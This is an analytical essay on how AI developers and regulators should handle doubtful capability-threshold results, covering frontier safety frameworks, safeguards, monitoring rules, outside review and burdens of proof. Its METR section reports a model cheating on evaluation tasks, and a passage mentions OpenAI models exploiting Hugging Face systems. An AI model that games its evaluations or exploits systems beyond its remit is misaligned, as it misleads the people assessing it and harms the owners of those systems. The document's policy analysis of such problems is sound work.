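The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds an early warning to what is otherwise a rule-in rule. The company defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it reaches them. An alert leads to a closer assessment. If the model has reached a critical level, then before general release an internal governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The alert threshold works like a guard band, but crossing it does not by itself require the full safeguards.

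### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards before it had decided whether the model needed them. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deploy them. Anthropic evaluated the model's abilities in that area and ruled out the need for stronger protections than ASL-3, but could not yet say whether the model was far enough below the threshold. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard.

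Anthropic described the decision as erring on the side of caution, which its policy allowed. According to the same announcement, the policy required the stronger safeguards for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently below the threshold. So Anthropic chose when to apply the safeguards, but it would have had to apply them if it had finished testing and was still in doubt. It reserved the right to remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

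A rule that requires safeguards unless a developer can rule out that its model has reached the threshold is easier to follow when the safeguards are ready and not too burdensome. For Anthropic, applying them unnecessarily would have been a moderate burden. They included more than 100 security controls and automated filters that used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic had also prepared them in advance. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to put them in place, even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, because it saw a growing risk that its next models would meet the threshold.

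OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology as a precaution. To meet the threshold for that rating, a model must give people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

OpenAI says its biology tests check whether a model supplies sensitive information about the stages of making a biological weapon, including laboratory troubleshooting, and whether it can use tools for relevant tasks, such as ordering materials online. These tests do not show whether a beginner would succeed in a real laboratory. OpenAI's written framework did not require safeguards in response to that doubt, but the company applied them. In this case it followed a rule-out rule in practice, although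 its policy was worded as a rule-in rule.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI used the language of a rule-out rule for Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

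The announcement cites internal evaluations from the preceding days and expert assessments, but gives no scores. The evaluations showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, where a model programs largely on its own. OpenAI called these evaluations preliminary and continued testing. In the meantime, it imposed stricter security on work with Astra, extended its monitoring, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

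Those steps fell short of a complete stop. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI may have thought its new controls met that standard, or that doubt about whether a model is Critical requires less than a finding that it is. The framework does not settle which view is right, because it has no rule for a model that might be Critical.

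OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the doubt about Astra and an earlier incident in which other OpenAI models had exploited systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

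The same post also contains a much narrower rule for security alerts. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule specifies what the teams must prove, the standard of proof, the deadline and the consequence of failure, while OpenAI's rule for capability thresholds specifies none of these for a doubtful result.

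On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company "now believe[s]" this, which suggests a judgement on all the evidence more than a fixed passing score. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, the evidence was public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, and Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop working attacks.

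A perfect score is strong evidence of skill at writing exploits, but it could not by itself show that Astra would succeed against many well-protected real systems, which is probably why OpenAI also relied on experts. OpenAI had already tightened its internal controls in August, so the most visible new consequence was a limited release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features.

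### Over one threshold and under the next

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's CB-1 threshold, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapon, but not CB-2, which covers new ones.

For CB-1, Anthropic has to judge whether a model gives significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For CB-2, it has to judge whether a model could replace a specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from the world's few hundred leading experts. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, and the resulting weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

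Nobody can safely test CB-2 directly, since a full test would involve designing and producing such a weapon. The evidence has to come from parts of the work or from harmless substitutes, and Anthropic must judge whether a model that succeeds on these could do the whole task. Under Version 2.2, any failure to rule out the equivalent threshold would have counted as crossing it, whereas Version 3.4 left Anthropic to decide how much doubt was acceptable.

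The practical difference between the two findings has also shrunk. The old policy was expected to require new, stronger safeguards, ASL-4, for the higher weapons threshold. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses of a CB-2 model, and to share the main threats and its recommendations with policymakers. The recommendation for the industry goes further, to safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat.

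### One model with three time horizons

Sometimes the doubt comes from how to score a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

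The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It completes three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 percent and the time horizon is below 40 hours. If the testers discard the four attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent, and the time horizon is 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the time horizon is above 40 hours.

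None of these methods is obviously right. If a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success assumes an ability the model did not show. More tasks of the same kind would not help, because the model would probably cheat on some of those too.

Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours. The estimate of 11.3 hours is below the limit, and the other two are above it. If the company ignores every other source of error, the probability that the model is over the limit depends only on how much weight the company gives the scoring method that produced 11.3 hours. The table shows whether the safeguards apply.

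| Weight on the 11.3-hour estimate | Probability of being over 40 hours | Rule in, s = 0.5 | Rule out, s = 0.5 | Rule in, s = 0.75 | Rule out, s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33% | 67% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 67% | 33% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | No | No | No | No |

If the company gives all three methods equal weight, the model has a 67 percent chance of being over the limit and a 33 percent chance of being under it. At a standard of 0.75, the company can't rule the ability in, and it is much further from ruling it out. Most plausible views about cheating leave the result undecided, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. If the limit were 10 hours, all three estimates would be over it and the burden would not matter.

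The company could reduce the doubt by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. As with the length of a test, a company that thinks its model is below 40 hours has more reason to pay for those runs under a rule-out rule than under a rule-in rule. A policy could also specify in advance how to score cheating, because a company that chooses the method after seeing the results can in effect choose the outcome.

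### The company as party and decider

In a court or agency hearing, a party that carries the burden of persuasion has to convince somebody else. A developer that applies a rule-out rule chooses the tests, supplies the evidence, carries the burden of persuasion and decides whether it has met that burden. The strictness of a standard such as "strong argument" then depends on how strictly the company applies it, and the company may have an incentive to be lenient because a finding that the model is over the threshold may delay a product.

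The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, four months before applying it to Claude Opus 5.5. In July, it clarified that its threshold for automated research would not be met if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic explains both changes and keeps a public record of them. In a legal dispute, the party with the burden could not rewrite the test it had to pass, though these changes may well be improvements.

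Outside evaluators can check what a model can do, whether the company's reasoning is sound, and whether the company followed its own procedure. METR, for example, estimates what a model can do. An evaluator with enough access to the model can run new tasks, look for better ways to elicit its abilities, and check the logs for cheating or refusals. OpenAI arranges independent tests of ability if it decides that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. In August, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra.

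Anthropic's policy is more specific about checking the reasoning. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Outside reviewers receive a copy, which the company may redact only as needed to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its analysis is sound, and they can publish their disagreements. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

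This outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. A mistaken finding that a model is below the threshold would therefore also remove the duty to have outsiders check the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases.

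Another outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could find that the chief executive never approved a Risk Report, but would not consider whether approving one was a mistake.

No outside evaluator makes the final decision in any of these cases. Reviewers may persuade or embarrass the developer, and their findings could later serve as evidence if a state sued the developer for breaking its framework. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

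## Arguments over who should carry each burden

A developer that applies its own policy decides what to do when the evidence leaves doubt. Lawmakers who want to make that decision instead have to assign the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, each of which can rest on the developer or the regulator.

### Four allocations

The table applies four ways of dividing the burdens to the 100-task test. "Yes" means the safeguards apply. The last two columns give the lowest score at which they apply when a single score is the only evidence.

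| Allocation | Nobody has tested the model | The regulator's run gives 55, the developer's 45 | Lowest score with safeguards, s = 0.5 | Lowest score with safeguards, s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator carries both burdens | No | No | 51 | 59 |
| The developer must produce evidence, and the regulator must persuade | Yes | No | 51 | 59 |
| The regulator must make a prima facie case, and the developer must then persuade | No | Yes | 50 | 54 |
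| The developer carries both burdens | Yes | Yes | 50 | 42 |

The table assumes that a complete filing meets the developer's burden of production, whatever the score. It also assumes that the probability needed for a prima facie case is 0.2 below the standard of proof, as in the earlier illustration.

The side with the burden of production loses if no test has been run, and the side with the burden of persuasion loses if two equally good test runs conflict. When there is a single score, which side carries the burden changes the cutoff by only one point if the standard of proof is 0.5, but by up to 17 points if it is 0.95.

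Under a demanding standard, requiring a prima facie case from the regulator protects developers more than one might expect. With a standard of 0.95, a score of 50 is in the undecided band but is too weak for a prima facie case, so the developer doesn't have to answer it. Lawmakers could require less evidence from the regulator at this stage, as pesticide law does. If a probability of 0.3 were enough for a prima facie case, the safeguards would apply from a score of 48.

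If the developer must produce evidence and the regulator must persuade, the developer gains nothing by leaving its model untested. The developer still wins a close case if it files complete test results.

### Who can supply the evidence more cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argue that courts can use the burden of production to save money. (They call it the "burden of proof" and treat the burden of persuasion as part of the standard of proof.) In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and either can pay to present it. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it supports that side's case. The other side never presents it, because the evidence would either hurt its case or support a case it would win anyway.

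Only one side therefore ever pays, and only when the facts support it. Applied to the AI example, the regulator should carry the burden if

```
P(over) × regulator's cost  <  P(under) × developer's cost
```

where P(over) and P(under) are the probabilities, before anyone presents evidence, that the model is over or under the threshold. Suppose the evidence would cost the regulator $3 million and the developer $1 million, and one model in five is over the threshold. The expected cost is $0.6 million if the regulator carries the burden and $0.8 million if the developer does. The regulator should carry it, although its evidence costs three times as much, because most models are under the threshold and would need no case at all. The answer changes once more than a quarter of models are over.

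Hay and Spier use the same reasoning to explain why plaintiffs usually carry the burden. If 90 percent of people obey a rule, and evidence costs the plaintiff 50 percent more than it costs the defendant, the plaintiff should still carry the burden unless the initial signs are at least six times as likely after a violation as after compliance. A surgical instrument left inside a patient may be such a sign. American taxpayers carry the burden in disputes over unpaid income tax because they have better access to their own financial records.

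A developer's control of the model and the logs weakens the case for putting the burden on the regulator. A regulator without access does not know what the evidence shows, so it has to pay for a test even when the model turns out to be under the threshold, and its expected cost in the example is then the full $3 million. The developer pays at most $1 million, and often less, because it would have tested the model anyway. Giving the regulator power to demand documents does not remove the difference. Hay and Spier include the cost of using such powers, and point out that an outsider who cannot tell which files matter may have to search them all.

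Their model also supports the inference in *Hammond Packing* that a party withholding evidence probably has bad evidence. If the decider knows that a developer has a reliable test result and could file it cheaply, the inference holds whether the standard of proof is 1 percent or 99 percent, because it is drawn from the developer's choice not to file.

However, the model assumes that the court sees either all the evidence or none. Hay and Spier justify this by supposing that if one side presents a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. A regulator cannot supply the rest without the developer's logs. Their reasoning therefore supports making the developer produce a complete record, but it doesn't settle who should lose if that record is inconclusive.

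### How the standard changes behaviour

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) studies how strong the evidence should have to be, mostly leaving aside ties and the burden of production. He argues that when a court punishes past conduct, the standard should depend on how it changes what people do beforehand. Demanding less evidence makes punishment more likely for both harmful and harmless acts, so it deters some harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones, an effect he calls chilling.

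Suppose a legislature lowers the standard of proof for fining developers that release a model over the threshold without safeguards. In response, two more developers add safeguards to dangerous models, each with a net benefit to society of $80 million. Ten others, whose models are harmless, cancel a release for fear of a mistaken fine, each at a loss of $10 million. The change is worthwhile because it gains $160 million and costs $100 million, but it would not be if only one developer had added safeguards. This calculation does not depend on the probability that a particular defendant's model was over the threshold.

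A stricter standard of proof can even increase the number of mistaken penalties. Kaplow explains that if people fear punishment less, more of them engage in harmless activities that might look harmful. More innocent people then come before the courts, and this increase can outweigh each person's lower chance of losing.

Kaplow treats licences, drug approvals and other decisions about future conduct differently from penalties for past conduct. For these decisions, the decider should compare the harm that a refusal would prevent with the benefits it would sacrifice, much as in the error-cost formula used earlier. For example, an examiner should want stronger assurance from someone who will drive a truck of hazardous chemicals than from an ordinary driver. Deciding whether a model needs safeguards before release concerns future conduct, while fining a developer afterwards penalises past conduct.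 A lawmaker could therefore reasonably put the burden of persuasion on the developer before release and on the state when it seeks a fine.

The two kinds of decision overlap when the prospect of refusal discourages investment, as it can in drug research. A developer that expects to need safeguards for every result near the threshold might avoid training useful models that are good at related but harmless tasks. It might also invest in better tests, which would be a benefit.

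Kaplow argues that the accuracy of the evidence roughly determines how many mistakes a legal system makes in total, while the standard of proof divides them between false positives and false negatives. Opening a developer's logs can reduce both wrongful restrictions and wrongful releases, whereas moving the burden of persuasion usually reduces one and increases the other. He also warns that officials can concentrate their resources on people they want to harm, such as political opponents, and that a demanding standard protects against this. If developers carried both burdens, a hostile agency could restrict a company's model without any evidence of its own. Requiring the agency to make a prima facie case would provide some protection.

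### The case for making developers prove safety

Many proposals to put the burden of persuasion on developers rely on the safety case, a structured argument that Google DeepMind's framework requires for models at a critical level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer must argue for a result, such as a risk below a stated level, not just show that it ran the usual tests.

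Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways already use safety cases, and companies in these industries need an approved one before they can build or operate certain facilities. The method developed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether following design rules made companies think hard enough about safety. Buhl and colleagues count Wasil and co-authors among the academics interested in applying it to AI.

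Supporters argue that developers know more about their models than regulators do and can choose tests suited to each one. The chapter *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for them. It recommends starting with broad principles and close supervision, then moving towards more specific rules.

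Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They advise lawmakers to err on the side of safety when data are limited and to leave a safety margin for uncertain estimates. They also recommend "affirmative safety", which encourages developers to demonstrate safety before harm occurs. Anthropic similarly recommended in 2026 that developers make a "strong argument" about catastrophic risk.

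American drug law shows what can happen when a company does not have to produce evidence of safety. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine sold in 1937. The manufacturer's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

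That history is a strong argument for making the company produce evidence. But a toxicity test would have settled the matter, so the example is little help in deciding who should lose when a competent test is inconclusive. Developers' better access to information also supports only a duty to produce it, since a developer could hand over everything while the regulator kept the burden of persuasion. The argument for placing that burden on developers as well has to rest on the consequences of mistakes, and it is strongest when a wrongful release could be catastrophic and the safeguards are cheap.

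### Proving that a model lacks an ability

The most serious objection is that nobody can prove a model is unable to do something, because better elicitation might have produced a success. If the law required certainty, no developer could meet the burden.

How serious this is depends on what the developer has to prove. A claim that a model completes fewer than half the tasks in a class under specified conditions is an ordinary statistical claim, and a score of 41 supports it at the 95 percent standard. Showing that the model almost never succeeds takes many more tasks. Even if the model fails every task in a random sample, the developer needs about 300 tasks to be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1 percent. These sample sizes account only for chance in the choice of tasks.

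Sampling cannot show that nobody could ever draw the ability out of the model, so safety cases make a more limited claim. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues add one buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompts and tools, and another for further training. Once improvements use up the buffers, the developer must prepare a new case. Similarly, if a developer's model scores 35 on the 100-task test and the developer expects a year of improvements to add 10 points, it could argue from a score of 45. If the forecast is exact, the model is about 84 percent likely to remain under the threshold, which satisfies a standard of 0.75 but not 0.95.

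This approach makes the burden possible to meet, but it moves much of the dispute to the size of the buffer. Forecasting how much elicitation will improve is harder than counting successes, and a developer has a reason to underestimate the improvement. A regulator could publish standard buffers so that developers do not choose their own.

The strength of the objection also depends on what happens if the developer fails to meet its burden. In the running example, a developer that cannot prove its model is under the threshold may still release it with safeguards, and may be able to argue that the safeguards work, as Buhl and colleagues suggest for more capable systems. The objection is much stronger if failure means a ban, or if adequate safeguards do not exist yet.

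### What critics of approval object to

Legal scholars have doubted whether regulators can run an approval system for AI. *Certified Safe* supports approval but quotes two of the main critiques. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI is poorly suited to a method that depends on "large samples and well-defined risks". Drug regulators can use a century of records to estimate, for example, whether a drug will cause heart problems, but advanced AI has no comparable record. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator must develop criteria for granting and revoking approval, often in advance.

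American rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001. The illustrative safety case in Buhl and colleagues sets a similarly precise target for an AI system, a yearly probability below one in ten million that it will cause an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody could verify such a figure for an AI model with today's tests. A capability threshold avoids part of this problem because it requires only an estimate of what the model can do.

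*Certified Safe* describes choosing the requirements as perhaps the most threatening obstacle. A regulator must list conditions that together show a model is ready for release, but it may overlook a danger, or two dangers may combine in a way that separate tests miss. The report also repeats Carpenter and Ezell's warning about the "Lucretius problem", the mistaken belief that no harm can be much worse than those people have already experienced.

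Supporters reply that approval does not require exact probabilities. A regulator could require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and could collect data by testing models in a protected environment. *Certified Safe* presents these as possibilities but treats the choice of requirements as an unsolved problem.

The critics' argument is persuasive against approval based on a general finding of "safety". Without agreed criteria, officials could approve or refuse every model depending on how strict they were, and a developer with the burden of persuasion would not know what to prove. The argument is weaker against a narrow rule about one measured ability. Missing knowledge would also make it harder for the regulator to prove danger, so if the burden moved back to the regulator, the same uncertainty would lead to permission.

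Leveson and others, whom Buhl and colleagues cite, argue separately that a safety case may give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review, and because the team that writes it starts from the conclusion it needs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Their opinion deserves some weight, but practitioners also have an interest in the method they use.

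### Small developers and slow decisions

A full set of tests costs about the same whatever the size of the company that files it. If it costs $2 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4 percent of it, and one with $20 million spends 10 percent. Buhl and colleagues answer that advanced models are so expensive to train that few companies would have to file, though they are unsure whether that number will stay small. They add that templates could reduce the paperwork. Schuett and colleagues assume that advanced developers can cope with uncertain rules, and say that more specific rules may be preferable if they can't.

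Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does for its heaviest duties, but a small company can still distil a dangerous model from a larger one. They might do better to keep the duty and reduce its cost, for example by having a public laboratory run a standard test for companies below a certain revenue.

The harm from delay is harder to estimate. According to *Certified Safe*, clinical trials can take a decade in total, and aircraft certification requires thousands of hours of flight. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a process ended, and its users would have lost its benefits. If the developer must persuade the regulator before release, it cannot release the model while the regulator is undecided.

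A deadline for the regulator would help, but its effect depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. The 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. If a missed deadline means approval, a developer that formally carries the burden can win because the agency ran out of time. If it means refusal, the deadline does not help the developer.

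Leaving persuasion with the regulator does not remove delay either. It means that the public bears the risk while the regulator builds its case.

### Selective reporting

A developer that bears the burden of persuasion has a reason to test repeatedly and file the best result. Suppose a model's true ability is 50 percent and the developer must prove at a standard of 0.75 that the model is under the threshold. The developer needs a score of 46 or less, and a single run produces a score that low about 24 percent of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and files only the lowest score, it succeeds about 75 percent of the time.

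If the regulator bore the burden of persuasion instead, the developer would need only a score of 53 or less, which it would get from a single run about 76 percent of the time. It would then have less need to select among runs, but also less reason to test thoroughly, so neither allocation produces good evidence by itself.

The duty to file every run works better if developers must also register each test before running it. With all five runs in the record, the decider would see about 250 successes in 500 tasks and would not find the model under the threshold. A dishonest developer could still hide a run, or submit one model and release another. *Certified Safe* notes that an employee who defied supervisors first alerted regulators to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which made its cars perform differently in emissions tests. It recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers in AI companies.

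It also takes a more hopeful argument from Carpenter and Ezell. Drug companies need the regulator to approve their next product, so they have a strong reason not to deceive it. AI developers replace their models even faster, so the same reason should apply to them. The argument fails for a company that expects one release to decide its future.

### Better evidence without moving persuasion

Compulsory disclosure is the mildest remedy. Buhl and colleagues describe a system in which developers send safety cases to a regulator that has no power to penalise them or restrict a release. The regulator learns what good practice looks like and gains experience before it receives stronger powers. This would correct some of the imbalance in information, but it would not change a score of 50. Disclosure also needs its own penalty, because a developer that loses nothing by withholding logs will probably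 withhold the important ones.

Independent retesting can settle many close cases. If a model's true ability is 55 percent and the standard is 0.95, a 100-task test leaves the result in the undecided band about 76 percent of the time, and a 1,000-task test does so only about 7 percent of the time. But these figures count only sampling error, and two teams that both misunderstand how to elicit an ability will agree on the wrong answer. Lawmakers would also need to decide who chooses and pays the testers, since a company that can replace a strict tester will be tempted to do so.

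Provisional safeguards could protect the public during the retest. A regulator that files a score of 50 might obtain safeguards for 90 days while independent testers run 1,000 new tasks, but it would still have to persuade the decider by the end of that period. If the model completes 480 tasks, it is about 90 percent likely to be under the threshold, and the safeguards end. If it completes 540, it is more than 99 percent likely to be over, and the safeguards stay. If a year of unnecessary safeguards costs the developer $10 million, 90 days cost about $2.5 million.

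American courts make similar temporary decisions. Kaplow notes that judges considering a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided, normally weigh the harm from each possible mistake along with the probabilities. For AI, the order would need a firm end date so that the regulator could not extend it by delaying the retest. The countdown to that date should pause while the developer is withholding the model or its records, because otherwise the developer could stall until the order expired.

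Lowering the standard of proof has a larger effect. If the regulator keeps the burden but the standard falls from 0.95 to 0.5, the safeguards apply from a score of 51 instead of 59. A safety margin like the one Raman and colleagues recommend can have the same effect. If the law set its threshold at 42 percent and kept the standard at 0.95, the safeguards would also apply from a score of about 51.

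Setting the regulator's standard of proof below 0.5, as with the 0.1 cutoff in the error-cost example, has nearly the same effect as putting the burden of persuasion on the developer. The remaining difference is that the regulator still has the burden of production, so it would lose if it filed nothing.
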